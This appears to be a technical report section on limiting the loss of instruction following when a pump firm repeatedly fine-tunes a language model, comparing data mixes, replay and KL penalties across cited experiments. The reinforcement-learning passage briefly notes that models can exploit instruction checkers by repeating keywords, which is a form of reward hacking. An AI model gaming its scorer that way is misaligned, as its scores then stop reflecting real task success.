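The method kept most of the specialised skill and recovered 92% of the lost IFEval score for mathematics models and 99% for programming models. It also helped on mathematics problems with format rules, which require both mathematical skill and instruction following. The original models solved 40.6% of these problems. The fine-tuned models solved 65.0% but followed all the rules only 21.3% of the time, while the combination solved 64.0% and followed all the rules 45.8% of the time.

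The method needs both the fine-tuned model's knowledge and the original model's ability to follow instructions. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the original nutrition models' estimates in English didn't get better when they received their own first answers, and the fine-tuned models still almost never replied in the right language when they received theirs.

The combination works less well when the original model is small. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often returned only the final result in a box and ignored the format rules. On the test of mathematics with format rules, the combination averaged 7.5 points below the original model for 7-billion-parameter models and 1.8 points below for 32-billion-parameter ones.

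The pump firm would have to run two models for each question, and customers would wait for both. Tang and colleagues describe the extra cost as modest, but many of their fine-tuned models wrote long solutions before the original model began. The pump model writes only a sentence or two, so the original model's reply would probably make up most of the firm's cost.

The original model may also miss a mistake about a new pump. If the fine-tuned model names the wrong seal kit, the original has no manual to check the answer against and may repeat the error in a correctly formatted reply. The engineers should therefore measure factual errors in the final replies as well as format.

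For a firm that retrains every quarter, the main advantage is that the model writing the final reply never changes. Even if the October specialist were terse and bad at following instructions, the original model could still turn its answer into a proper letter. But the specialist still has to understand the request well enough to supply the right facts. If four rounds of training have damaged that ability too, the original model will get a poor draft.

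## How much general data to mix in

A careful training method reduces forgetting but rarely prevents it, so the pump engineers will probably want to include general examples in each round as well. More general data should protect instruction following better, but it takes up training time and may slow how quickly the model learns the manuals. All the evidence on the best share of general data comes from single training runs, and few studies compared more than two or three shares.

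### The mixed loss

When SFT uses both kinds of data, it minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L(mixed) = (1 − λ) · L(domain) + λ · L(general)

L(domain) is the average loss on the pump examples, L(general) is the average loss on the general examples, and λ is the share of general data. At λ = 0 the model trains only on pump examples, and at λ = 1 only on general data.

A toy model shows why the first general examples might help most. Let θ be the distance that training moves the model, where 0 is the original model and 1 is the model that pump data alone would produce. Suppose L(domain) is ½(θ − 1)² and L(general) is ½kθ², where k sets how strongly the general examples resist movement. The mixed loss is then lowest at

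θ = (1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λk).

If k is 5, a general share of 30% reduces the movement from 1 to 0.32. Raising the share to 50% reduces it only a little more, to 0.17. The movement reaches zero only when the mix contains no pump data. General examples have no effect on a model that still fits them perfectly, so they counteract the pump data only after the model has moved.

A real model has billions of parameters, so it could in principle learn the manuals without changing its other behaviour. Thinking Machines considered this possibility but didn't observe it. Training on raw documents even made the model worse at answering questions about those documents than it should have been.

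### Counting examples or counting tokens

"30% general data" can mean 30% of the examples or 30% of the tokens, and these can differ greatly. Suppose the pump firm mixes 70 pump examples with 30 general ones, and the pump answers average 30 tokens and the general answers 340, as in the biomedical experiments by Shi and colleagues. The pump answers then total 2,100 tokens and the general answers 10,200, so general data make up 83% of the answer tokens.

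In general, if a share r of the examples is general, and the average answers have G tokens in the general data and D tokens in the domain data, the general share of tokens is

rG / (rG + (1 − r)D).

To make general data 30% of the tokens, the firm would need fewer than four general examples in every hundred. If it trained on 2,000-token extracts from manuals instead, general data that made up 30% of the examples would be only about 7% of the tokens.

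λ is the token share if the training software averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, and the example share if it first averages within each example. The token share depends on which tokens are included in the loss. Thede and colleagues calculated the loss only on answers, so a long extract in a prompt would add nothing to the domain's share. Training on the same extract as a raw document would normally count every token.

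It also matters whether general examples replace pump examples or are added to them. If the firm keeps all its pump data and wants general data to be 30% of the tokens, the total number of tokens grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. At 50%, it doubles. If the firm keeps the total fixed instead, the model trains on less of the manuals, and that alone may explain a lower pump score.

### Company documents mixed with chat

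The experiment closest to the pump firm's situation is the one in which Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents. Thinking Machines couldn't replay the model's pretraining text because it didn't have access to that text. Instead, it had Qwen3-8B write new answers to the prompts in Tulu 3, a broad public collection of chat and instruction-following examples. It then trained the model on different mixes of the documents and this chat data.

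| Training mix | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |

Training on documents alone lowered the model's IFEval score by 40 points, from 85 to 45. With 30% chat data in the mix, the score fell only 6 points, to 79, so the recovered fraction is (79 − 45)/(85 − 45), or 0.85. Given the size of IFEval, a different sample of prompts could plausibly give a value anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.95.

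The mixed model gained 18 points of document knowledge, compared with 25 for the model trained on documents alone. It therefore gained about a quarter less knowledge but kept most of its instruction following. The smaller gain may be partly because the mix contained fewer documents, since knowledge rose with the document share. A firm that kept all its documents and added chat data might lose less knowledge, but training would take longer.

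No mixing ratio preserved the original score of 85%. Even training on chat alone lowered it, although the model had written the chat answers itself. The toy model predicts no change in that case, so competition between documents and chat can't explain the whole drop. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers evidently lowers the score by itself, and a higher share of general data can't prevent that.

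### Product codes and a much larger loss

A similar pattern appeared in a domain much further from ordinary text. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system for the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The RecGPT Team added 65,536 new tokens to Qwen3-14B as product codes, with two codes for each product. It then trained the model to translate between codes and product descriptions, and to predict which products a shopper would click next.

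In the first of two training stages, about 10% of the data was general text, including mathematics, programming, medical text and instruction-following examples. In the second stage, general tasks made up about 20% of the data. The team chose that share partly so that the model would still produce valid JSON and follow prompts with several constraints.

The original model scored 81.5% on IFEval, the version trained without general data scored 23.3%, and the version trained with it scored 75.6%. Including general data therefore recovered 90% of the loss. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the original model scored 94.3%, the version trained without general data scored 4.7%, and the version trained with it scored 92.7%.

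This comparison is strong evidence that general data can prevent a collapse, but the collapse was probably not a complete loss of knowledge. The version without general data scored 0.12% on MMLU, while a model that had only forgotten facts could still score about 25% by guessing among the four options. More likely, it had stopped giving answers in a form the test could score, perhaps because it replied to everything in the formats of its product tasks. Its IFEval score might also overstate how well it still followed instructions, since a reply containing only a product code would pass a rule against commas.

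General data didn't harm the product tasks either. The model translated between codes and text about equally well with and without it. When the team tested the model's recommendations against shoppers' later clicks, the hit rate for product categories was 30.5% with general data and 22.5% without. Both versions trained on the same product-code data, so here the general examples didn't replace any of it. Predicting what a shopper wants also draws on knowledge of the world, which would make general ability more useful than it is for recalling a company document.

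The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* compared general-data shares of 10% and 20% only with using none, so it doesn't show that they were the best shares. In a later stage, which taught the model to compress its reasoning, general reasoning examples made up about 70% of the data, so the right share evidently isn't fixed for a given model, even within one project. It's also unclear what the 20% measures. If it is a share of examples, general data could have supplied most of the answer tokens, because the answers to many of the product tasks are just two codes.

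### Adding instruction-following examples

A large share of general data doesn't guarantee good instruction following if few of the examples train it. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), by a team at the telecoms company ZTE, describes training Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model not yet trained as an assistant. The team's chosen mix had 44,000 mathematics examples, 17,000 programming examples and 89,000 general ones. The resulting model scored 77.1% on IFEval, and adding dedicated instruction-following examples raised this to 82.3%. Qwen's own assistant version of the model scored 82.6% with its reasoning mode off.

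The ZTE result shows that a mix with nearly 60% general text can fall about five points short on IFEval, and that a targeted addition can close the gap. It doesn't show recovery in the sense that matters to the pump firm, because the ZTE model started from the pretrained version and never had the 82.6% score to lose. There is also no damaged score from which to calculate a recovered fraction.

It is also weak evidence about out-of-distribution instruction following. The team kept an instruction-following example only if its answer passed automatic checks. The 54 checkers covered keywords, length, format and letter case, which are also the main kinds of instruction in IFEval. The team discarded training examples that closely resembled test prompts but, as with *Olmo 3*, that doesn't remove the kinds of constraint the test uses. The model may have learned only to follow those kinds of constraint,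 and the team didn't run IFBench to check.

Results in the same work suggest that IFEval can understate a gap in instruction following. A version trained only on mathematics scored 6.1 points below Qwen's assistant on IFEval but 12.8 points below it on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a broader test. The team published the LiveBench breakdown only for models trained on mathematics, so it's unclear whether the dedicated examples would also have closed the larger gap.

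The label "general" did not reliably indicate what a model would learn from an example. A model trained only on the other general text scored 75.8% on IFEval, compared with 76.5% for the mathematics model and 79.1% for a model trained only on programming. Each score comes from a single run, and some of the differences are within chance. But the team had favoured long examples when choosing its general text, and in its tests on mathematics data, short examples preserved IFEval scores better. Longer examples helped reasoning but seem to have hurt precise instruction following.

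Cleaning the data may matter as much as changing the ratio. In one set of 100,000 examples, the ZTE team found 7,106 whose answers failed verification. Removing them raised the IFEval score from 81.2% to 83.4%, without any dedicated instruction-following data. The gain is only about 12 prompts, so part of it could be luck, but wrong answers are worth removing anyway.

### Where general data did not reliably help

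Thede and colleagues found no systematic benefit from general data. Their result deserves weight because they measured much more than IFEval. Their main legal SFT mix contained about 30,000 legal examples and 30,000 general ones. They tested the effect of the general half in two ways, using three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

In one test, the researchers replaced the whole legal mix with the same number of examples from Tulu 3. Training on this general data still caused forgetting. Compared with models trained on the legal mix, these models followed instructions slightly worse and refused fewer unsafe requests, but they kept to required output formats better and left out less of the relevant information. In the other test, the researchers removed the general half of the legal mix and kept the total amount of training the same. The general examples had protected some abilities but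 worsened the loss of others, particularly in default behaviour and in how the models carried out instructions.

Some researchers concluded that forgetting is a general result of post-training, not specific to narrow domains. The Thinking Machines result from training only on chat data supports this, because that run included no narrow domain. The disagreement is over whether general data reduces forgetting when training does include a narrow domain.

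Differences between the experiments might explain this, although these explanations are inferences that nobody has tested directly. One difference is how much damage there was to prevent. Thede and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.000001 and a single pass through the data. With their usual legal mix, instruction following fell only slightly in the Qwen and Gemma models, though much more in the Llama models. Training on documents alone cut the Thinking Machines model's IFEval score by almost half. If the legal examples alone would have done little harm, general examples had little harm to prevent, and small side effects could easily outweigh the benefit.

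The domain data were also very different. The legal examples were instructions with answers, covering several tasks such as summarising, answering questions about documents and analysing cases. Training on them therefore also trains a model to respond to requests. Company documents and product codes provide much less of that training, so the general examples would have to provide more of it.

The choice of comparison may also have hidden a benefit. The test with Tulu 3 compared a half-general mix with an entirely general one. In the company-document experiment, 30% general data already gave most of the benefit, so comparing 50% with 100% would probably have shown little difference there as well. This doesn't explain the result of the test that removed the general half completely. But that test averaged results from SFT and DPO, and DPO caused little forgetting to begin with, so the average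 would understate any benefit under SFT alone.

Finally, the answers in the general data came from public datasets rather than from the model, so training on them could have moved the model away from its usual behaviour.

If these inferences are right, general data should help the pump firm a lot when it trains hard on raw manuals or one-sentence answers, and less when it trains gently on varied pump tasks that already include letters, summaries and format limits. Rewriting its pump data to add this variety might let the firm use a smaller share of general data, but no experiment here compares the two approaches.

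### Mixing domains in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the mixture consists of prompts and scorers instead of example answers. *Olmo 3* compared training on several domains at once against training on one domain at a time. The mixed runs earned lower rewards during training, but their scores on downstream tests were no lower. Mixing also reduced the over-optimisation that occurred when the model trained on IFEval-style instructions alone.

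The lower reward is therefore not a reason to reject a mix. A model trained only on checkable instructions can earn a very high reward by exploiting the checker, as in the flower-shop example. Adding tasks with other scorers makes this less rewarding, because repeating keywords doesn't solve a mathematics problem. This explanation fits the results, but others are possible.

Skills left out of the mix can still decline. In *NebulaExp-8B*, the ZTE team continued training its model with GRPO on 27,500 mathematics prompts, 14,500 instruction-following prompts and 11,000 programming prompts. IFEval rose from 77.1% to 81.0%, but AutoLogi, which tests logical reasoning, fell from 81.1% to 78.1%. The instruction-following prompts came from the RLVR-IFeval dataset, so the IFEval gain is again weak evidence that the model follows unfamiliar instructions better.

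The share of prompts can also be misleading in GRPO, because a prompt provides no reward signal when all its sampled answers get the same score. Suppose 30 of every 100 prompts test general instructions, and the model already passes 20 of those every time. If the other 10 and all 70 pump prompts still produce both right and wrong answers, general instructions supply only 10 of the 80 prompts that provide a signal, or 12.5%.

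Before training, the ZTE team removed prompts that its model always passed or always failed. In a smaller test on 10,000 prompts, this barely raised the average across 11 benchmarks, from 59.9 to 60.2. Removing these prompts also makes the stated ratio more meaningful. The pump firm has a reason to keep a few of the prompts its model always passes. They contribute nothing while the model follows instructions well, but they would start producing a training signal if pump training made the model fail them.

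### Some data help in only one direction

General examples probably aren't interchangeable, although setting a single share for general data treats them as if they were. Siboni and Rostami (2026) tested how different kinds of training examples affect one another in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 papers on the control of movement into eight types of task, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, criticisms of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

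Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types. The researchers left out one type, the target, and measured how well the model did on it after training on the others. They then fitted a simple equation:

accuracy on the target = baseline + the sum of the effects of the types included.

Training on one type of data can raise or lower accuracy on another. In Qwen3-32B, using definitions in place of an average type of data raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to a mix lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. A measure of similarity between data types can't capture this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions.

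One harmful type of data could cancel most of the benefit of the rest. Before this training, Qwen3-32B answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly, and training on all seven other types raised that only to 22%. When the researchers used their equation to choose the types and left out the criticisms and two others, accuracy rose to 34%.

The researchers recorded predictions for eight such changes of mix before testing them. The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for a prediction of no change. With only 24 trial runs, the researchers could choose mixes almost as well as with the full experiment. The effects were similar across model sizes and in a Mistral model, so a firm might be able to run its trials on a small model. They were less consistent on a second collection of papers, although that collection had far fewer training and test examples.

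Siboni and Rostami prove that a rise in accuracy with the number of types of data shows that the average type helps, but not that every type does. The same reasoning applies to the share of general data. If 40% general data works better than 20%, the extra examples helped on balance, but some kinds may still have done harm.

These experiments tested question answering, not instruction following, and a program scored the open answers by their similarity to answers from GPT-5-mini. Choosing data for one target also lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.4 points compared with an equal mix of all types. The pump firm can use the same method but can't rely on these numbers. If its general data consist of chat, writing, programming and format exercises, it could train once on all four and once with each one left out. Comparing those five runs would reveal any kind of data that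 clearly harms instruction following.

Other ways of choosing a ratio depend heavily on what the developers maximise. The ZTE team gave each domain a share of the mix in proportion to how much it had improved the average benchmark score. This produced the team's best average, 61.0, compared with 55.0 for Qwen's assistant. But IFEval was only one of the 11 benchmarks, and on IFEval the chosen mix scored 5.5 points below the assistant. For its reasoning model, the team trained on several trial mixes, fitted a regression to their scores and used it to predict a better mix. Either method could work for the pump firm if instruction following counted heavily enough in the score.

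### A small ratio sweep

The engineers can find a workable share with five training runs. General examples could make up 0, 10, 30, 50 and 100% of the answer tokens. They should start every run from the same model and use the same learning rate. The first four runs should also use the same pump data, with any general examples added to it, so a lower quiz score can't be due to missing manuals. For the 100% run, they drop the pump data and train on as many general tokens as the 50% run used.

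The run without general data gives the damaged score used to calculate the recovered fraction. The run with only general data shows how much instruction following the model loses from fine-tuning itself. Including the smaller general sets in the larger ones also helps, because otherwise an unlucky selection of examples could look like an effect of the ratio.

After each run, the engineers give the model the pump quiz, IFEval and the firm's own test of standing instructions, and compare the answers prompt by prompt. They hold back IFBench until they have chosen a share. Suppose the original model scored 28% on the quiz and 80% on IFEval, and the runs give these invented results:

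| General share of answer tokens | Pump quiz | IFEval | Recovered fraction on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 68% | 0 |
| 10% | 88% | 73% | 0.42 |
| 30% | 87% | 76% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 83% | 77% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 31% | 77% | 0.75 |

The 30% share is the sensible choice. Raising it to 50% adds one point on IFEval, which is about five prompts and could be chance, but it lowers the quiz score by four points and makes the run 40% longer. The last row suggests that a higher share wouldn't recover the remaining three or four points. The engineers would have to change something else to recover them, such as the learning rate or the source of the general answers.

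Before settling on 30%, the engineers should repeat that run and the runs at the next lower and higher shares with a different random seed. If 10% and 30% then look equally good, 10% takes less compute. They can then run IFBench on the chosen model. If the recovered fraction is much smaller on IFBench than on IFEval, they should look at the content of the general data before raising its share.

The January result is only a starting point for April, because the April round begins from a model that has already changed and no published sweep covers a second round. The engineers could test the January share again along with one lower and one higher share, which takes three runs instead of five. They also need to recalculate the number of general examples each time. If the April answers average 60 tokens instead of 30, keeping general data at 30% of tokens takes about 7 general examples in every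 hundred, compared with fewer than 4 in January.

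## Which general data to use and who should write the answers

After the pump firm settles on a share of general data, it must choose the prompts and decide whose answers the model will learn from. The answers could come from a public dataset, a stronger model, the original model or its latest version. The most careful comparison of these sources covers only one round of training. The few experiments with several rounds mostly test something other than general instruction following.

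### Saving the original model's answers

Shi and colleagues proposed InstructReplay, in which the original model writes the general answers. They took 9,600 prompts from a public collection, split equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation. Before any domain training, the original model answered each prompt once, at temperature 1 with a limit of 512 tokens. The researchers saved the answers without checking whether they were correct.

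Each training update then used 32 domain examples and 32 saved general answers, a ratio of 1:1, and minimised

L = L(domain) + 0.25 · L(replay).

L(domain) is the ordinary SFT loss on the domain answers. L(replay) measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. At every position t in a saved answer y to a general prompt x, it compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens:

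L(replay) = E[(1/T) Σₜ KL(p₀(· | x, y before t), p(· | x, y before t))].

Here p₀ is the frozen original model, p is the model being trained, T is the length of the saved answer, and E is an average over the saved answers.

Suppose a saved answer is a letter written in lowercase, and the text so far ends with "dear friend,". The original model gives "i" a probability of 0.8 as the next word and leaves 0.2 for everything else. If the model in training gives the same probabilities, the penalty at that position is zero. If it gives "i" a probability of 0.4, and we count everything else as one alternative, the penalty is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.33. Training then pushes the probability of "i" back up.

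The saved answers were long and made up more than 90% of the answer tokens, but the loss averages within each answer first, so their length did not give them more weight. With a weight of 0.25, replay had a fifth of the total weight. Shi and colleagues chose that weight after trying 0, 0.25, 1 and 4 on two models in one domain. At a weight of 4, Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less but learned about a quarter fewer new facts.

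Averaged over three models and two domains, InstructReplay reduced the drop in scores on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4. For example, SmolLM3 scored 70.8% on IFEval before training on biomedical facts, 9.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.5% after InstructReplay. With InstructReplay, it also learned the facts at least as well, answering 198 of 512 questions correctly, compared with 190 after ordinary fine-tuning. Replay didn't reduce domain knowledge here, probably because the general answers were added to the domain examples and didn't replace any. This required about three million extra answer tokens per model.

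### What each comparison isolates

The researchers also moved the penalty to other text, changed who wrote the answers, and replaced the full probabilities with ordinary SFT on the saved words. All the versions with replay used the same weight, number of steps and ratio of examples, except that the penalty on domain answers needed no extra examples. These are the average changes in points:

| What the model trained on besides the new facts | IFEval | Average loss on five general tests | Gain on new facts |
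|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Original model's probabilities on the domain answers | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Original model's probabilities on unprompted samples | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| The dataset's own answers to general prompts | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Original model's sampled answers to general prompts | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Original model's full probabilities on those answers | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

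The gain on new facts barely changed, so the versions differ mainly in what they preserved.

Penalising changes on the domain answers hardly improved the IFEval score. At those positions the penalty interferes with learning the new facts, and it doesn't directly constrain how the model writes a letter. But this version also had only about a tenth as many positions to constrain, so the weak result could be due to the choice of text, the smaller amount of it, or both.

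The comparison with unprompted samples is cleaner. The researchers generated these samples by giving the original model only the marker that begins a text and letting it continue. They matched each sample's length in tokens to that of the corresponding saved answer. Unprompted samples recovered 68% of the lost IFEval score, while full probabilities on answers to general prompts recovered 94%. The difference was especially large for instructions to begin or end with a certain phrase, which the models followed 55% and 88% of the time, respectively. The penalty evidently works better on text that looks like an assistant answering someone.

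The researchers used ordinary SFT on the same general prompts and changed only who wrote the answers. IFEval fell by 7.4 points with the dataset's answers and by 4.0 with the original model's. The scores come in steps of 1/120, which implies a subset of 120 IFEval prompts and a standard error of about four points per score, so that gap is fairly small. The dataset's answers did more damage on other benchmarks, especially in SmolLM3, whose MMLU score fell by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other.

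Part of the problem seemed to be formatting. About half of the dataset's academic answers opened with an empty section for reasoning, and SmolLM3 learned to produce one. The researchers removed those sections and retrained the model, but its MMLU score didn't recover, and its average loss on the general tests got worse. They couldn't say which feature of the answers had caused the damage. A firm that uses a public dataset should test the resulting model, because cleaning up obvious flaws may not be enough.

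The last two rows use the same saved answers, so comparing them isolates the effect of full probabilities. The 1.4-point difference on IFEval could easily be chance. When the researchers combined learning and forgetting into one score, they couldn't distinguish the two versions in any of the six settings. This helps the pump firm because ordinary SFT needs only the saved text, while using full probabilities also requires running the original model throughout training.

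Shi and colleagues also tried having the original model rewrite the domain answers in its own words, without any general data. This reduced the average loss to 11.5 points, but IFEval still fell by about 25 points and the models learned fewer facts. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. In one case, the source used the abbreviation INGP without expanding it, and the rewrite included an invented full name. The same could happen with the pump firm's part codes.

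These results come from models with three to four billion parameters, trained for only 300 updates. The tests and the replayed prompts both cover instruction following, mathematics and programming. A model might keep these abilities and still lose others that the saved answers don't cover, such as refusing unsafe requests or handling long documents, neither of which the researchers tested.

### Samples that need no prompts

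*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduced the use of unprompted samples. The method suits a firm that has no general dataset, because the model generates all the text. When given only the marker that begins a text, a small Llama assistant produced passages like those in its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

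The researchers then trained this assistant to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether applied to the unprompted samples or to public pretraining text from a different family of models. But ordinary SFT on that public text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because SFT trains the model to imitate unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions about that text.

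Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, not with IFEval. This may explain why unprompted samples looked better in their experiment than in the one by Shi and colleagues, where the samples also preserved MMLU scores but not IFEval scores. Marek and colleagues also used different settings. They used one replay example for every four domain examples and tried weights of 1, 3 and 10, so the later comparison doesn't show how well their full method would protect instruction following.

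Their result suggests that a firm that already has a public chat dataset could keep its answers but apply the KL penalty to them, so that the model doesn't have to imitate someone else's style. Shi and colleagues didn't test this combination, because they used only ordinary SFT on the dataset's answers.

Better replay data can't help a model that has no capacity left for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues pretrained a very small model until it was close to its capacity, then trained it on Spanish. With a strong penalty, it kept its English but couldn't learn enough Spanish. A larger model or one with less pretraining could do both. A small pump model trained on several manuals every quarter might eventually reach a similar limit, but no experiment has shown how many rounds that would take.

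### Reconstructing the original prompts

Developers rarely publish the instruction data used to turn a model into an assistant. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to approximate the unpublished prompts. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then wrote a request. They collected 100,000 such requests, many about programming, mathematics and reasoning.

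Three models, including GPT-4 and the Llama model being trained, each wrote three answers to every request. The same three models scored all nine answers, and the researchers kept the best. They then trained Llama on a mix of 83% general data and 17% medical questions and answers, and compared their general data with eight public datasets.

| General data in the mix | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | Average of four tests |
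|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 81.0 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| Public datasets (range) | 80.4 to 82.7 | 15.4 to 22.3 | 35.9 to 38.8 |
| Reconstructed requests, one answer from Llama | 81.3 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Reconstructed requests, best of Llama's three answers | 81.7 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Reconstructed requests, best of nine answers | 81.9 | 23.3 | 39.2 |

The reconstructed requests preserved mathematics performance better than any of the public datasets. This supports choosing general prompts that cover everything the original model was good at, not just casual conversation. But IFEval scores stayed about the same with every mix, so the experiment doesn't show how to prevent a loss of instruction following. The learning rate was also very low, at 0.000001.

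Ding and Wang attribute the benefit mainly to the requests, but even their simplest version replaced both the requests and the answers in the public datasets, so either could be responsible. Choosing among nine answers from several models improved the average by only 0.4 points over using a single answer from Llama, which is hardly worth the expense for a firm on a budget. They report neither a medical score nor the result of training on medical data alone, so we can't tell whether the model learned medicine or how much damage the medical training would have done by itself.

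### When the developer has released the data

If the pump firm had downloaded a model whose developer had published the post-training data, it could have reused some of that data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to handle Welsh, British customs and work in a computer terminal. The general data combined 15,000 examples from Nemotron's post-training data with about 10,000 answers and reasoning traces that Nemotron generated. Together they made up about 22% of the training examples.

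With reasoning on, the new model matched the original on IFEval at 90.2% and scored 73.8% on IFBench, up from 69.7%. With reasoning off, its score rose from 79.9% to 81.0% on IFEval and from 37.4% to 41.8% on IFBench. The IFBench gains in both modes are encouraging, but four points is only about 12 prompts. The Welsh data may also have contributed, because 20,000 of its examples were translated from an instruction-following dataset.

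The report doesn't include a 120-billion-parameter model trained without the general data, so nobody can calculate a recovered fraction for it. Drayson also tried the idea on a four-billion-parameter version. Its IFEval score was 88.7% before training, 86.1% after training without the model's own answers and 88.2% after training with them. That would be a recovered fraction of 81%, but the loss was only 2.6 points, and Drayson changed other training settings between the runs. The model's own answers also didn't restore its score in school mathematics, which fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without them and to 81.1% with them.

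The small model did worse with its reasoning mode off. Its IFEval score fell from 83.7% to 80.0% even with its own answers in the mix, and to 76.9% after Drayson added synthetic Welsh conversations. This drop was one reason for including Nemotron's released data in the final mix. Released data and the model's own answers may work well together, but we can't tell from these runs how much each contributed.

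### How a model's own answers can weaken it

Training a model on its own answers doesn't fully prevent the loss of instruction following. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers to general prompts, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, although the data contained no new subject and no other model's style.

The proposed cause is the randomness of small samples. Suppose the model opens 70% of its letters with "Dear". A batch of 32 letters contains about 22 such letters on average, but the number typically varies by two or three, so one batch might contain 25 and the next 19. Each update moves the model slightly towards the batch it was just trained on, so the stored answers gradually become off-policy.

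The stored answers should still move the model back towards the original on average. Shi and colleagues show that, at any given position, if the original model p₀ wrote the next token, the expected SFT update is the same as the update from KL(p₀, p). Individual updates vary randomly around that average. With the Adam optimiser, this noise can matter even when the average update is close to zero, because the steps hardly get smaller. This would help explain why a falling learning rate stopped the decline for Thinking Machines, though the company didn't test the explanation.

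Using full probabilities removes this source of noise. At the start of training the two models give the same probabilities, so every KL penalty is zero and the replayed answers cause no update, whereas a sampled word always causes one. In the InstructReplay experiment, full probabilities beat sampled answers by only 1.4 points, which suggests that noise did little harm in those short runs. It could do more in longer runs or at higher learning rates.

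The pump firm can still use the original model's answers, which prevented most of a much larger loss in the company-document experiment. Thinking Machines also found that answers from Qwen3-8B preserved that model's chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. But the firm should expect a small loss to remain, and that loss affects who should write the answers in later rounds.

### Who should write the answers in round five

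By the following January, the pump firm has run four rounds and is preparing a fifth. Either the original model or the October model could answer the general prompts. In the first round, the original model was also the most recent one, so the InstructReplay experiment can't show which is the better choice.

Suppose replay keeps each new model within three IFEval points of whichever model wrote the general answers. If the original model scored 80% and writes the answers every time, the fifth model should score about 77%. If the latest model writes them, each new model learns from answers that already reflect the earlier losses, and the score could fall by 15 points over five rounds. Training on short pump answers probably changes the model in the same way every quarter, so the losses would add up instead of partly cancelling out, as random changes would.

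*Break Step* (2026) shows how a model's errors can pass to the next generation through the text it writes, using eight small language models repeatedly trained on samples from the previous generation. By the third generation, five had drifted slowly, and their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was between a third higher and about twice as high. The other three lost coherence, and some of their output turned into lists of words or switched languages.

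For one of the slowly drifting models, the result was the same whether each generation started from the base model or from the previous generation, so the drift must have passed through the training text. If the October model writes the pump firm's general answers, restarting from the original download may not remove all the inherited damage. But the firm's case is milder, because its training also includes new manuals and the firm can check the answers.

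*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studied models that keep adjusting to new inputs after deployment, and there too a fixed teacher worked better. Over long sequences, a teacher that followed the student accumulated errors, while a fixed one kept the model from collapsing. This is only distant evidence about language models, but it agrees with the experiment by Sick and colleagues in which copying the teacher from the latest student removed most of the gain.

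The best evidence for using the latest model comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained three assistants on eight tasks in sequence, including summarising meetings and completing code. After each task, the latest model answered some prompts from earlier tasks, and the researchers kept the answers that scored best. These replayed answers amounted to only 1% of the next task's data. The table shows how many points each earlier task lost, on average, by the end of the sequence:

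| Model | No replay | Dataset's answers | Latest model's best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.1 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Selecting among the model's own answers was essential. With 10% replay, the Qwen2.5 model lost 0.7 points using the best of its own answers, 1.4 using the dataset's answers, and 3.5 using the worst of its own. The model's confidence in an answer was a reasonable substitute for a proper score on most tasks, but in arithmetic, selecting by confidence kept some wrong answers that the model was confident in.

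Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured tasks that the models learned during the sequence. The original models had never trained on these tasks, so they couldn't have written equally good answers. By contrast, the original model could already follow general instructions, and later rounds of training may have damaged that ability.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), an older experiment that covers both cases, Huang, Cui and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early assistant, on five tasks in turn. A pretrained model wrote new prompts in the style of earlier data, and the latest version of the assistant answered them. The researchers kept these answers unchanged at later stages. When the general instructions were answered, the latest version was still the original Alpaca, so its answers were used in all five rounds.

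A judge model preferred the original Alpaca's general answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 21.1% of the time. After the five tasks, that rate was 8.8% without replay and 19.7% with replay, so replay recovered 89% of the loss. Replaying real examples from Alpaca's own training data gave 19.5% to 20.1%, so who wrote the answers made little difference here. Huang and colleagues tested general chat only at the end and didn't try having later models rewrite the general answers. Their result is still some of the most direct evidence that a fixed set of general answers can protect an assistant over several rounds.

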